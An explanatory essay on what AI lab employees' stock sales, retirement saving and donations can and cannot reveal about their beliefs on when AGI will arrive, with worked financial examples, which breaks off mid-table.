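# What AI lab employees' personal finances reveal about their beliefs on AGI timing

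## The question, and how AI lab staff are paid

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. OpenAI uses the term for AI that beats humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Many people at AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced systems, say that AGI is only a few years away. An estimate of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline, and a short timeline puts it within about five years.

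AI lab employees have mortgages and tax bills, and many own a lot of company stock. In August 2026, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $7 billion of shares back to the company, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity (their shares and similar claims on the company), according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Other staff may well be paying into a 401(k), the tax-advantaged retirement account that many US employers offer.

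Most of these acts can be read in opposite ways about equally well, though critics treat each one as revealing a private belief. They argue that someone who sells must doubt that AGI will soon multiply the company's value, and that someone who saves for old age must expect the 2050s to look much like the present. But a person who expects AGI in three years might also sell now, either to enjoy the money first or because they think money will lose its importance afterwards. Whether such choices can separate believers from doubters depends on what lab staff claim about timing and how much freedom their pay gives them to act on it.

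### What lab staff say about timing

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By that it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The same month, according to CNBC, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis told reporters in London that he expected AGI in five to ten years. Most of that range falls outside what counts as a short timeline.

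By September 2026, some of the talk was about AGI's arrival rather than forecasts of it. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model that month, and Axios reported that the company's leaders openly invoked AGI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

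Other staff give dates for catastrophe, which are only indirectly timelines for AGI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in the same month, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, in a line quoted by the blogger Goedecke. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. AI that could kill everyone would presumably be at least AGI, so both men must give AGI some real chance of arriving soon, but Hubinger's estimate is compatible with a best guess of either 2028 or 2034. It also allows up to a 90% chance that he will be alive and need an income in 2036.

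It is much harder to tell how opinion divides among the thousands of staff who make no public statements. Coxon thought that the labs differ in culture. According to Fortune (2026), he said OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the risks and feel stuck in a race. This is one man's impression as he was leaving one of the two companies, but it is some reason not to assume that all lab staff share a single timeline.

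### Whose money it is

Press accounts often group together current lab staff, former staff, and AI safety researchers who never worked at a lab, even though their finances differ. Hubinger and Pachocki work for companies that pay partly in equity, and what they do with it bears directly on the question. Former employees such as Coxon may keep the shares they earned and can often join company-run sales. OpenAI's August buyback was open to both current and former staff, so its total doesn't show how current staff behaved.

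Outside researchers have no employee stock to sell. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an Atlantic article whose subtitle refers to "the industry's apocalyptic voices", opens with Nate Soares, who told the magazine that he does not put money into a 401(k). Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has spent years warning against the labs' work. Goedecke similarly cites Eliezer Yudkowsky to show that AI researchers sincerely fear extinction. Yudkowsky has published on the danger since at least 2008, but he has never worked at a lab either. Both men may be sincere, but their savings are not evidence of what an engineer at OpenAI believes.

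Some figures also include investors. According to the headline of Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, OpenAI and Anthropic "staff" are cashing out $14 billion, but in the article's first lines that estimate covers early employees and investors together.

### From grant to cash

AI labs pay employees a cash salary plus equity, usually as options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, or as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at no charge. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus over 1.1 billion in other forms of equity compensation (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). The company sold its shares to the public at $83, so the average option was worth about $80.

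Lena, a hypothetical engineer, joins a private lab in January 2023. Her salary is $300,000, and she receives options to buy 80,000 shares at $3 each.

She cannot use them yet. Employees gain ownership of their equity over time through vesting, which commonly takes four years at technology companies. A quarter of Lena's options vest on each anniversary (many employers switch to monthly steps after the first year). If she quits after eighteen months, she leaves with 20,000 and forfeits the rest. Anyone adding up an employee's wealth could therefore mistake unvested equity for equity the employee has decided to hold.

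Staff at private companies may owe tax on stock compensation before they can sell any of it to pay the bill, as Wilson notes. With one common type of US option, the holder owes income tax when she buys the shares, even if she has no one to sell them to. The tax is on the difference between the price she paid and what the shares are worth that day. In early 2025 Lena buys 10,000 of her shares for $30,000. The lab's latest valuation puts them at $13 each, so she has a taxable gain of $100,000 and, at an assumed combined rate of 45%, owes $45,000. She has now spent $75,000 on shares she can't yet sell. Other kinds of grant are taxed at different times, and restricted stock units at private companies often produce one large tax bill when the company goes public. In either case, an employee may have to sell at the next opportunity, whatever she thinks about AGI.

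Staff of a private lab usually sell their shares through a tender offer, an organised sale at a set price, within limits. The buyer can be an outside investor or the company itself, as when OpenAI bought shares in August 2026. The Japanese investor SoftBank's offer to OpenAI staff in December 2024 shows the usual terms. Fortune (2024) reported that staff could sell only if they held stock units issued more than two years earlier, which excluded recent hires, and that they had until December 24 to decide whether to sell and how much.

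Labs run these sales largely to retain staff. Wilson reports that Javier Avalos, head of the data firm Caplight, described the pressure on a company to offer cash once its staff have been fully vested for a while. The sales happen irregularly. OpenAI had completed at least eight in five years by June 2026, while Anthropic held its first only in May 2025.

Lena's lab holds a tender offer in February 2026 at $25 a share, with a sale cap (the most that any one person may sell) of $250,000. She sells the 10,000 shares she owns, which reaches the cap exactly, so her take-up (the fraction of the permitted amount that she sells) is 100%. But 60,000 of her options had vested by then, so she has kept five-sixths of her vested stake. A journalist could truthfully report either that she sold everything she was allowed to or that she kept most of her stake, and readers would draw opposite conclusions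 about her confidence in the company.

A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), comes next, after which anyone can buy the shares on an exchange. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Under the terms of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a listing, existing holders could sell some shares in the offering alongside the new ones the company issued. The stock opened at $111.50, closed its first day at $97.17, and stood at $88.30 a day later. If Lena's lab lists at $83 as well, her 50,000 remaining vested options are worth $4 million before tax, and the 20,000 still to vest are worth another $1.6 million.

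Most of that stays out of reach during the lock-up, a period after a listing, traditionally 180 days, when insiders may not sell. The lock-up is meant to prevent heavy selling from driving down the price. The law firm Cooley (2025) adds that IPO investors dislike seeing insiders rush to sell, since it may mean the insiders have little confidence in the company.

Anthropic's lock-up opens in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the schedule:

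| When | Shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day | up to 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow each earnings report over the next year. The first-day batch belonged to directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, but not the founders. The December to February batches also include Class N shares, which belong mainly to strategic business partners, so a day of heavy selling in January may have little to do with staff.

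Even after a lock-up ends, an employee who knows company secrets cannot trade whenever she likes. US law forbids trading on important information that the public lacks, and a researcher who has seen an unreleased model work may have plenty of it. Most listed companies therefore let staff trade only during a window of some weeks after each earnings report. The alternative is a 10b5-1 plan, a schedule of sales that the employee fixes in advance. Morrison Foerster's *Answers to Common Questions about Rule 10b5-1 Plans* explains that such a plan gives her a defence against a charge of insider trading even if she knows something important on the day a sale goes through. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, ordinary staff must wait 30 days between adopting a plan and making the first trade, while directors and officers must wait 90 to 120 days.

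Usually only top executives and some finance and legal staff use such plans. In July 2026 Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic was considering requiring them for everyone. According to 董's article *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the company wanted to keep information flowing freely among employees after the listing, and staff would no longer be able to choose when to sell or how much.

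If Lena adopts a plan in December 2026 to sell 2,000 shares a month from February, a sale in September 2027 reflects what she believed nine months earlier. She may have changed her mind about AGI since then. The rules are most restrictive for employees who have seen unreleased models, whose opinions would be the most valuable because of what they have seen.

### Why look at money at all

One reason to study these choices is that many people distrust what AI lab employees say. When Coxon's resignation spread online, many readers refused to believe that insiders feared extinction. Goedecke recounts that some called it a campaign for regulation or self-promotion, and others a way to raise AI companies' share prices. People can make forecasts at little financial risk, and may even profit from them. Employees who sell shares give up whatever those shares would later have earned, and those who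 put money in a retirement account mostly cannot spend it that year without a penalty. People tend to make such decisions more carefully than forecasts, and have less reason to make them for show.

But a costly choice can have many causes. Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information* notes that insiders' sales can look like orderly risk reduction or a signal of conviction. Jonny Jonson, a wealth adviser whose firm has AI company employees among its clients, mentions paying off a house and paying for college. *AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans* (Gioino, 2026), which uses Jonson as its main source, also points out that an AI company employee's salary, career and stock can all fall together, so an adviser would suggest moving some of the money elsewhere to believers and sceptics alike.

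A more basic problem is that hardly anyone outside the companies can see individual employees' financial choices. US law requires directors, top officers and very large shareholders of listed companies to report their trades, but ordinary engineers don't have to. After Anthropic's first day of trading, MarketWatch could report how many shares insiders were free to sell but had no way of knowing how many they sold.

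Most figures for employees' personal wealth are modeled estimates. Fore puts the average Anthropic employee's stake at over $40 million. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 of the company's about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million. If both are roughly right, close to half the staff, and perhaps more, have less than a quarter of the average. Someone with $2 million in stock faces quite different decisions about selling than someone with $200 million, but a company total combines their holdings.

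The remaining evidence is what employees choose to disclose. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays New York Times reporting that many staff put family homes and help for relatives ahead of luxury cars, and that some are looking into charitable gifts worth millions. These accounts are probably true of the people who gave them, but employees who spent their money on a bunker or a luxury car have less reason to talk to a reporter.

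## Whether money will matter after AGI

An engineer who expects AGI in 2029 still has to decide whether she will want money in 2035. People who work on AI often say "money won't matter after AGI", but they use the phrase to make at least five different claims, which have different consequences for anyone with savings.

| Claim | What follows for a saver |
|---|---|
| Money will cease to exist, because an AI or a government allocates everything directly | Cash and shares are worth nothing afterwards |
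| AI will produce so much that everyone's needs are met | Nobody needs savings to live well, though savings may still buy extras |
| Today's holdings won't carry over, because of seizure, redistribution or loss of control to AI | Savings are worth less on average, and it matters which assets they are in |
| Nobody will be alive to spend it | Savings are worth nothing, but money spent on preventing this could be worth a lot |
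| Money will survive, but it does more good before AGI than after | Spend or give now, and keep enough to live on until AGI arrives |

It is hard to tell from a person's finances which outcome she expects from AGI. Someone who expects universal plenty and someone who expects extinction might both stop paying into a pension. Someone who expects governments to seize AI companies might keep saving but sell her AI shares.

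### OpenAI's warning and Musk's advice

OpenAI's website used to tell investors that they could lose everything and should think of their investment as a donation, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*, published while the company was trying to become more profit-oriented. The notice added that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This wording expresses only uncertainty, which is compatible with every claim in the table and also with money mattering more than it does today. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* went further by presenting it as a warning that money may become obsolete.

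The notice also had a legal purpose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui traced the donation line to the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, which also stated that the subsidiary might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. OpenAI capped the returns of investors and employees at the time, so even staff who expected AGI to make the company enormously valuable could collect only part of the gain. OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. *Our structure*, the OpenAI page that once carried the notice, now states that all shareholders own the same traditional stock and share proportionally in any rise in its value. The legal arrangement that the notice described no longer exists, so the notice's removal is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI changed their mind about money.

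*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 prospectus told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. The prospectus also warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power, and Nolan counts possible nationalisation among its notable political risks. These warnings concern extinction and the loss of one's holdings, whereas OpenAI's notice didn't say why money might not matter. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a listed risk isn't a forecast. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That risk alone would lower the expected value of a saved dollar by at most a quarter.

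Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, went much further in January 2026. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said on a podcast. "It won't matter." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes this view to his expectation that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and that robots will eventually outnumber people. He predicts that everyone will then receive a universal "you can have whatever you want" income. Some months earlier, he had said that money itself would become irrelevant.

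Musk's retirement advice depends both on abundance and on someone distributing it. A factory full of robots doesn't by itself give a retired teacher any claim on what the robots make, and Musk didn't explain who would pay this income or why they would keep paying it. He described himself as "more optimistic" than most, but he is the richest man in the world, and his own retirement doesn't depend on being right. A worker who takes his advice could be poor in old age if the abundance hasn't arrived by 2046.

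### Why capital might matter more than ever

L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) is the best-known argument on the other side. He uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software, as well as the money that pays for them. He assumes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all of today's paid work.

Rudolf first observes that rich people currently find it hard to turn money into results. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, but SpaceX, which started two years later, overtook it. (A reader disputed Rudolf's further claim that SpaceX was the poorer of the two.) Talented people are rare and hard to identify, and many care more about their own projects than about a higher salary. AI removes most of these obstacles. A company can copy its best AI researcher as many times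 as it can pay for the computing, so wealth would buy results much more reliably than it does now.

Workers meanwhile lose their bargaining power. Since the industrial revolution, states have needed skilled and reasonably contented populations to stay competitive, and Rudolf thinks this is a large part of why they treat people decently. A government whose economy and army run on AI need not fear strikes. He also doubts that politics would even out wealth later. *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that he cites, finds that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might well prevent poverty. But people who held capital when AI replaced labour would keep their lead more or less permanently, since nobody could overtake them by working harder.

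Many readers took this as advice to save hard, which Rudolf had not intended. He later wrote that he was "not really interested in whether someone should save", and that opening with the line about money had probably been misleading. He was writing about what happens to ordinary people once the powerful no longer need them. He acknowledges in the essay that AI raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, but adds that he would be slightly sad if a reader took a job at Anthropic to build up personal capital.

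A year later, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, covered the financial consequences more fully. It explains why growing fortunes have not so far captured all of the economy's income. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, each additional piece earns less, while workers, who now have better tools, earn more. In developed countries capital has historically received 20% to 40% of all income. If robots can do the workers' part as well, this limit disappears and capital's share rises towards 100%.

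In such a world, Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with people who start out rich, save most of their income and invest for long-run growth. They expect company shares to pay more than a cheap house near Kansas City, which contributes nothing to making computers or robots and which future quadrillionaires won't want to live in. Shares in private AI start-ups should probably pay even more, but mostly only founders, early employees and large investors can get them. They recommend that anyone who wants to catch up with the richest get into such firms early and take unusually large risks, but warn that most people who do this will go bust.

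A lab employee who accepted all of this might keep all her shares. But the advice is for people who care about their rank in the future distribution of wealth. Someone who wants only a comfortable life doesn't need to gamble on owning a noticeable fraction of the world.

### Whether today's owners would keep their wealth

Trammell and Patel say that their forecast of extreme inequality holds only if governments redistribute little. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* adds several assumptions that they left unstated: that humans survive, remain the main owners of capital, and invest sensibly in a world full of minds much better than theirs, and that everyone respects private property without limit. A saver could lose her money if any of these assumptions failed. *On owning galaxies*, an online essay, attributes the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies to "a huge lack of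 imagination".

One reader of *Capital in the 22nd Century* argued that the human share of all capital could shrink towards zero even if nobody took people's existing assets. Fast technological change creates new kinds of assets. AIs would understand these sooner than people would, and ordinary index funds might not include them.

In a reply to Rudolf, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo listed other ways holdings could be lost. AI might escape human control, or a war over AGI might kill the saver. The people who control AGI might deliberately make society more equal, or they might make it less equal and reward people they favor, regardless of how much those people had saved. The economy might also run on commands, without money.

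Rudolf thought it more likely that people would keep what they owned. Unless people augment themselves to keep up with superintelligent AI, their main advantage is that they start out owning most things, and if property rights fail, their chances of survival look poor anyway. If he is right, a saver who survives will probably still have her money. This is a fairly good argument against the fear that AIs will seize people's wealth, but it gives little reason to doubt that a well-meaning government would redistribute it, since a government could take most of a large fortune without endangering its owner.

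In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt permanent inequality, ranging from extinction to life in virtual worlds where anyone can be rich. He considers heavy taxation quite likely. Voters tolerate large fortunes today partly because capitalism drives growth. He suspects they would be less tolerant of immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and that a tax that kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would eventually make everyone equal.

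Trammell and Patel agree that democracies should find redistribution easier once they no longer have to reward hard work. They worry more about wealth moving abroad. An investor who dislikes one country's taxes can put all her new money in another. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, or in less than a year if it earns 100%.

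How a government redistributes wealth matters a great deal to lab employees. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell suggested that a government could levy a broad tax, buy shares in companies such as Anthropic, and distribute them to everyone. He hoped not to see a populist proposal to expropriate a single well-known company instead. Existing shareholders would benefit if the government bought shares but lose if it expropriated their company. An engineer with most of her wealth in a famous lab is unusually exposed to expropriation, and could reasonably sell some of her shares and put the proceeds in an index fund.

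Alexander recommends index funds too, for a different reason. The computing revolution didn't enrich IBM in the end, and the internet didn't enrich Yahoo, so the companies that build AGI may not be the ones that profit from it.

### What more money would buy

Kokotajlo thinks saving for life after AGI is a bad plan even if the saver survives and keeps everything, and he says this is what people like him mean when they say money won't matter. He expects a person to be able to buy a planet for what a house costs today. Someone who lives in a cheap flat for years to save half her income gives up a lot of comfort now, and in return she may own a whole planet instead of half of one, which would hardly improve her life.

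Two readers replied with examples of wants that aren't satisfied so quickly. One said that twice the wealth might buy twice the lifespan, which Kokotajlo called a good point, provided that lifespan depends on wealth and isn't a right that governments guarantee. The other expected money to buy intelligence, health and energy, which today's billionaires can't get much more of at any price.

Whether growth from AGI makes saving more or less worthwhile depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as she gets richer. Suppose her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that every doubling adds the same amount, and AGI multiplies her whole fortune by 1,000. A dollar saved today becomes $1,000, but each of those dollars adds only a thousandth as much to her satisfaction, so saving is exactly as attractive as if her wealth had not grown. Growth makes saving less worthwhile,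 as Kokotajlo believes, if the value of an extra dollar falls faster than in this example, and more worthwhile if it falls more slowly.

Alexander imagines that in the first years after AGI, investments grow a thousandfold annually and everyone gets a UBI of $50,000. A person with no savings who invests half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. She would still be far behind someone who started with $1 billion, but she would have no practical need for the money she didn't save in the 2020s. The rate of return is made up, and the calculation assumes that small investors can get it, which Trammell and Patel doubt.

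Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) mocks well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He thinks AI will most likely bring either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with only a "tiny shoreline" of outcomes where oligarchs own everything. Even then, he jokes, Amodei has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the losers will each get a moon. He would rather people spent these years doing something worth remembering. One reader who sided with Rudolf objected that the argument depends heavily on rich people staying generous towards distant strangers through enormous cultural change. That seems to me a fair criticism of the joke's premise, though in an economy that large, even a little generosity would provide a lot.

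People who want to do good with their money, by contrast, can hardly run out of uses for it. Kokotajlo accepts that such money will still be valuable after AGI, but it will then compete with the savings of nearly everyone else on Earth. He puts those savings at around $100 trillion, whereas only billions of dollars now go towards influencing how AGI turns out.

Another participant in the exchange roughly estimated the value of giving $1 million now compared with saving it until after AGI. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is two billionths of it. Few other owners will share the donor's aims, so after AGI her $1 million might buy ten times that much influence over the things she cares about, which is worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. If donors will spend $10 billion on AI safety before AGI anyway, and another $10 billion would cut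 the risk by one percentage point, then $1 million given today cuts it by one in a million, which makes giving now about 100 times as valuable as saving. The one percentage point is a guess, and the factor of 100 changes in direct proportion to it. The participant thought that other reasonable guesses could favour saving.

### What would stay scarce

Prices exist because some things are scarce, so money has a use as long as people want to trade scarce things. Rudolf made this point against the idea that money will disappear, but made an exception for an economy in which a single AI plans everything. Economists who study AGI have mostly argued about which goods would stay scarce, because the owners or makers of those goods will collect most of the income.

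Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, thinks that human involvement might be one of them. He calls the goods and services that people value partly because a person took part the "relational sector". In one of his experiments, participants bid real money for an art print, and they offered much more when told that a person, rather than an AI, had made it. When Imas's team told other participants that there would be 500 copies, bids for the human print fell a lot, while bids for the AI print stayed about the same. He thinks that buyers of a unique print pay for a connection with the artist, and that they already see AI art as a commodity. The experiment tested only art prints, but Imas would also include other services in the relational sector, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis in person after machines have done the rest of the work.

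In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for the human touch could come to dominate spending. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods that a person consumes and L the quantity of human-made ones, and let her satisfaction be

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose machine-made goods can give a consumer up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods at most 1. If she consumes K machine-made goods and L human-made ones, their prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human-made ones. L stays at 1 because the number of people per person can't grow. Human-made goods receive about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and about 99% when K is 10, because another machine-made good is by then almost worthless. Robot owners would then earn very little,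 and AI shares would be a disappointing investment. Trammell remarks that the best preparation might be to learn the banjo instead of buying Nvidia.

He doesn't expect this to happen. Many things besides human company would remain scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and minerals. Mining already makes up 1.2% of the US economy, about twice the total wages paid in arts, entertainment and recreation. Armies and law firms can absorb endless resources because each side wants more than its rival. Some people will always want more years of life or more money to give away. They will save the most, so they may end up owning most of the wealth. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and plenty of people would turn down a free theatre ticket if they had something much better to do that evening.

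Inventors also keep adding to the list of things to buy. On the podcast, Trammell imagined a medieval Mongolian trying to predict the effects of automation, who might conclude that people will soon have all the horses, yurts and yoghurt they want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Computing offers evidence for both sides. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on them has fallen, which is what happens when people have nearly as much of something as they want. But Patel noted that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more in mid-2026 than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out.

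Trammell's central prediction is that labour's share of income will fall. Imas declines to make a prediction because nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep humans involved in most kinds of work. Both assume that people will still use money. Their models are little help in predicting whether savers will keep their money because, as Imas said, the models contain no politics.

### Which arguments depend on when AGI arrives

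Most of these arguments include no date for AGI. Trammell and Patel say they make no claim about when it will come, and they cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines able to do all human work was just after 2100. Their conclusions about capital would be the same if AGI came in 2030. Rudolf's argument about bargaining power and Musk's about abundance don't depend on the date either.

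Such views affect a saver's plans if she expects AGI before she means to spend the money, which for a pension can be decades away. A 30-year-old engineer usually can't withdraw from her 401(k) without a penalty until she is 59½. If she thinks AGI will make savings useless, she has reason to stop contributing even if she doesn't expect it until 2045. A colleague who expects AGI in 2029 but agrees with Trammell and Patel about what comes next has reason to save more than either of them would without these views. Someone who inferred their timelines from their pension contributions would wrongly conclude that she expects AGI sooner than he does.

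Kokotajlo's argument for spending now depends more on the date. Money can influence how AGI turns out only before it arrives, so a donor who expects it in three years has to give soon, while one who expects it in thirty can invest first and give later. The date also matters for buying the house and enjoying it. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2045, someone who ran down her savings by 2030 because she expected it that year will have little left for fifteen years in which money matters as much as it does now.

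## What short timelines predict about selling, saving and giving

Lena, the hypothetical engineer with a stake in her lab, faces the same comparison whether she is thinking about shares, a pension or a gift. She should keep a dollar for later only if its expected usefulness then, weighted by the chance that she will be alive and still own it, exceeds its usefulness now. In symbols, she keeps the dollar if

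p × E[R × m₁] > m₀

Here p is the chance that she is alive and still owns the money at the later date, and E is the average over the futures in which both are true. R is the amount the dollar will have grown to by then, after inflation. The usefulness of a dollar to her is m₀ today and m₁ at the later date. It can include a holiday, a feeling of security or the good that a donation does.

Suppose Lena would spend the dollar in 2046, and set m₀ at 1. In ordinary times she might expect the dollar to double by then. A dollar in 2046 might be 0.8 times as useful to her as one today, because she will be richer, and she might put p at 0.95. The left side is then 0.95 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.52, so she keeps the dollar.

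Now she becomes convinced that AGI will arrive in 2029. If she thinks it carries a large risk of catastrophe or confiscation, p might drop to 0.5 and the left side to 0.8, so she should spend the dollar. If she expects plenty for everyone, m₁ might drop to 0.1 and the left side to 0.19, which is a stronger reason to spend. But if she mainly fears that AI will take her job, a dollar in 2046 might be 1.5 times as useful to her as one today. The left side would then rise to 2.85, and she should save more. The numbers are invented, but the same 2029 timeline can favor either spending or saving, depending on what she expects AGI to do.

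Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply related reasoning to the whole economy in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They argue that people who expect either explosive growth or extinction save less, and that the smaller supply of savings pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). In the online post that preceded the paper, they inferred from low long-term rates that either AGI is probably decades away or the markets are badly wrong.

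### Five futures and four acts

The previous section described several views of what money will be worth after AGI. For an employee who owns part of a lab, it also matters which company profits. The table shows how four acts would turn out in each of five futures for an employee who must choose without knowing which future is coming.

| Future | Sell shares | Hold shares | Save for old age | Give now |
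|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI soon | Protects her if an expensive stock falls | Pays off only if the lab does better than buyers already expect | She will need the money | Does good, though she could have waited |
| AGI, and her own lab gains | She misses most of the rise | Makes her very rich | Helpful, though her shares may make it unnecessary | May affect how AGI turns out, but she could have given far more later |
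| AGI, and a rival gains | Rescues most of her wealth | Loses most of her wealth | Valuable, especially if she loses her job | May affect how AGI turns out, and the shares would have lost value anyway |
| AGI makes savings unimportant | Worthwhile only if she spends or gives the proceeds in time | No benefit | Wasted | Among the last gifts that can make a difference |
| Catastrophe | Worthwhile only if she spends the proceeds in time | No benefit | Wasted | Did not prevent it, though it may have made it less likely |

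An employee who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2029 can rule out only the top row. Each act does well in some of the other four rows and badly in others, so she also needs beliefs about the outcome to decide what to do.

Most people assign some probability to several rows. Suppose an engineer puts an 80% chance on AGI arriving before she retires, and a saved dollar has a value of 1 in a normal retirement. If savings are worthless after AGI, the dollar has an expected value of 0.2, and she might reasonably cut her pension saving by about four-fifths. But suppose that after AGI there is an even chance she needs the money badly, and that the dollar is worth 3 if she does and nothing if she doesn't. Its expected value is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.4, so she should save more than a colleague who expects a normal retirement.

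In some economic models, the second case is the normal one. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households receive AI labour in proportion to their wealth when it arrives. Those who expect it therefore have an extra reason to save, and will accept a lower return on their savings to get a larger share. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) carries the abstract of a later paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which safe interest rates fall to nearly zero even though AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains the mechanism. AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, so the people who hold mostly safe bonds, and who set the price of those bonds, may expect to be poorer even as the economy booms.

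This motive for saving should be weaker among lab staff with large equity stakes than among ordinary workers. A recent hire whose shares have not vested is closer to an ordinary worker, so she might have good reason to save a much larger part of her salary than a senior colleague with the same timeline.

Fear of losing a salary to AI can also be a reason to hold AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden AI advance that raises total consumption by half but lowers the typical household's by a quarter. AI shares do well then, so households pay extra for them as insurance. With a 1% chance of such an advance each period, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends is roughly double that of other shares. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, who reports that one of its propositions is wrong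 as written, though not the ones used here. The argument supports holding shares in AI companies in general, but an employee's own lab is poor insurance because she could lose both her job and the value of her shares if a rival wins.

Timelines have a more direct effect on giving to AI safety, which has to come before AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reports on a simple model of how fast donors should spend what they have set aside. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within a decade, they should spend 5% a year for that decade and 1% to 2% afterwards. If it has an even chance of arriving by around 2050, spending should peak at 3% a year, and if that date is a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years. The model leaves out a lot, including the difficulty of turning extra money into research quickly. But even if it is roughly right, expecting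 AGI in ten years rather than about thirty changes annual spending by only two percentage points, which an outsider could hardly detect in one donor's records.

### Why a believer sells too

An employee who is very optimistic about her company still has good reason to sell stock, though critics treat selling, more often than any other act, as an admission of doubt. Tom, a colleague of Lena's who joined earlier, has $2 million in cash and $10 million in stock. He thinks the stock is equally likely to triple or fall by 80%. His expected gain is 0.5 × 200% − 0.5 × 80% = 60%, which most investors would consider very good.

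If Tom cared only about the expected number of dollars, he would keep all his stock. Most people care more about losing their last few million than about adding a few more to a fortune. A common way to represent this is logarithmic utility, the assumption from the previous section that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Let x be the amount, in millions of dollars, that Tom leaves in stock. Ignoring tax and any return on cash, he ends up with 12 + 2x if the stock triples and 12 − 0.8x if it falls, so he should choose x to maximise

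0.5 ln(12 + 2x) + 0.5 ln(12 − 0.8x)

At the best value of x, the gain from leaving one more dollar in stock exactly balances the loss:

2 / (12 + 2x) = 0.8 / (12 − 0.8x)

The solution is x = 4.5, so Tom should keep $4.5 million in stock and sell $5.5 million, more than half his holding, even though he expects the stock to do extremely well. He will then end up with either $21 million or $8.4 million.

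| Choice | If the stock triples | If it falls 80% | Equally good certain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all $10m in stock | $32m | $4m | $11.3m |
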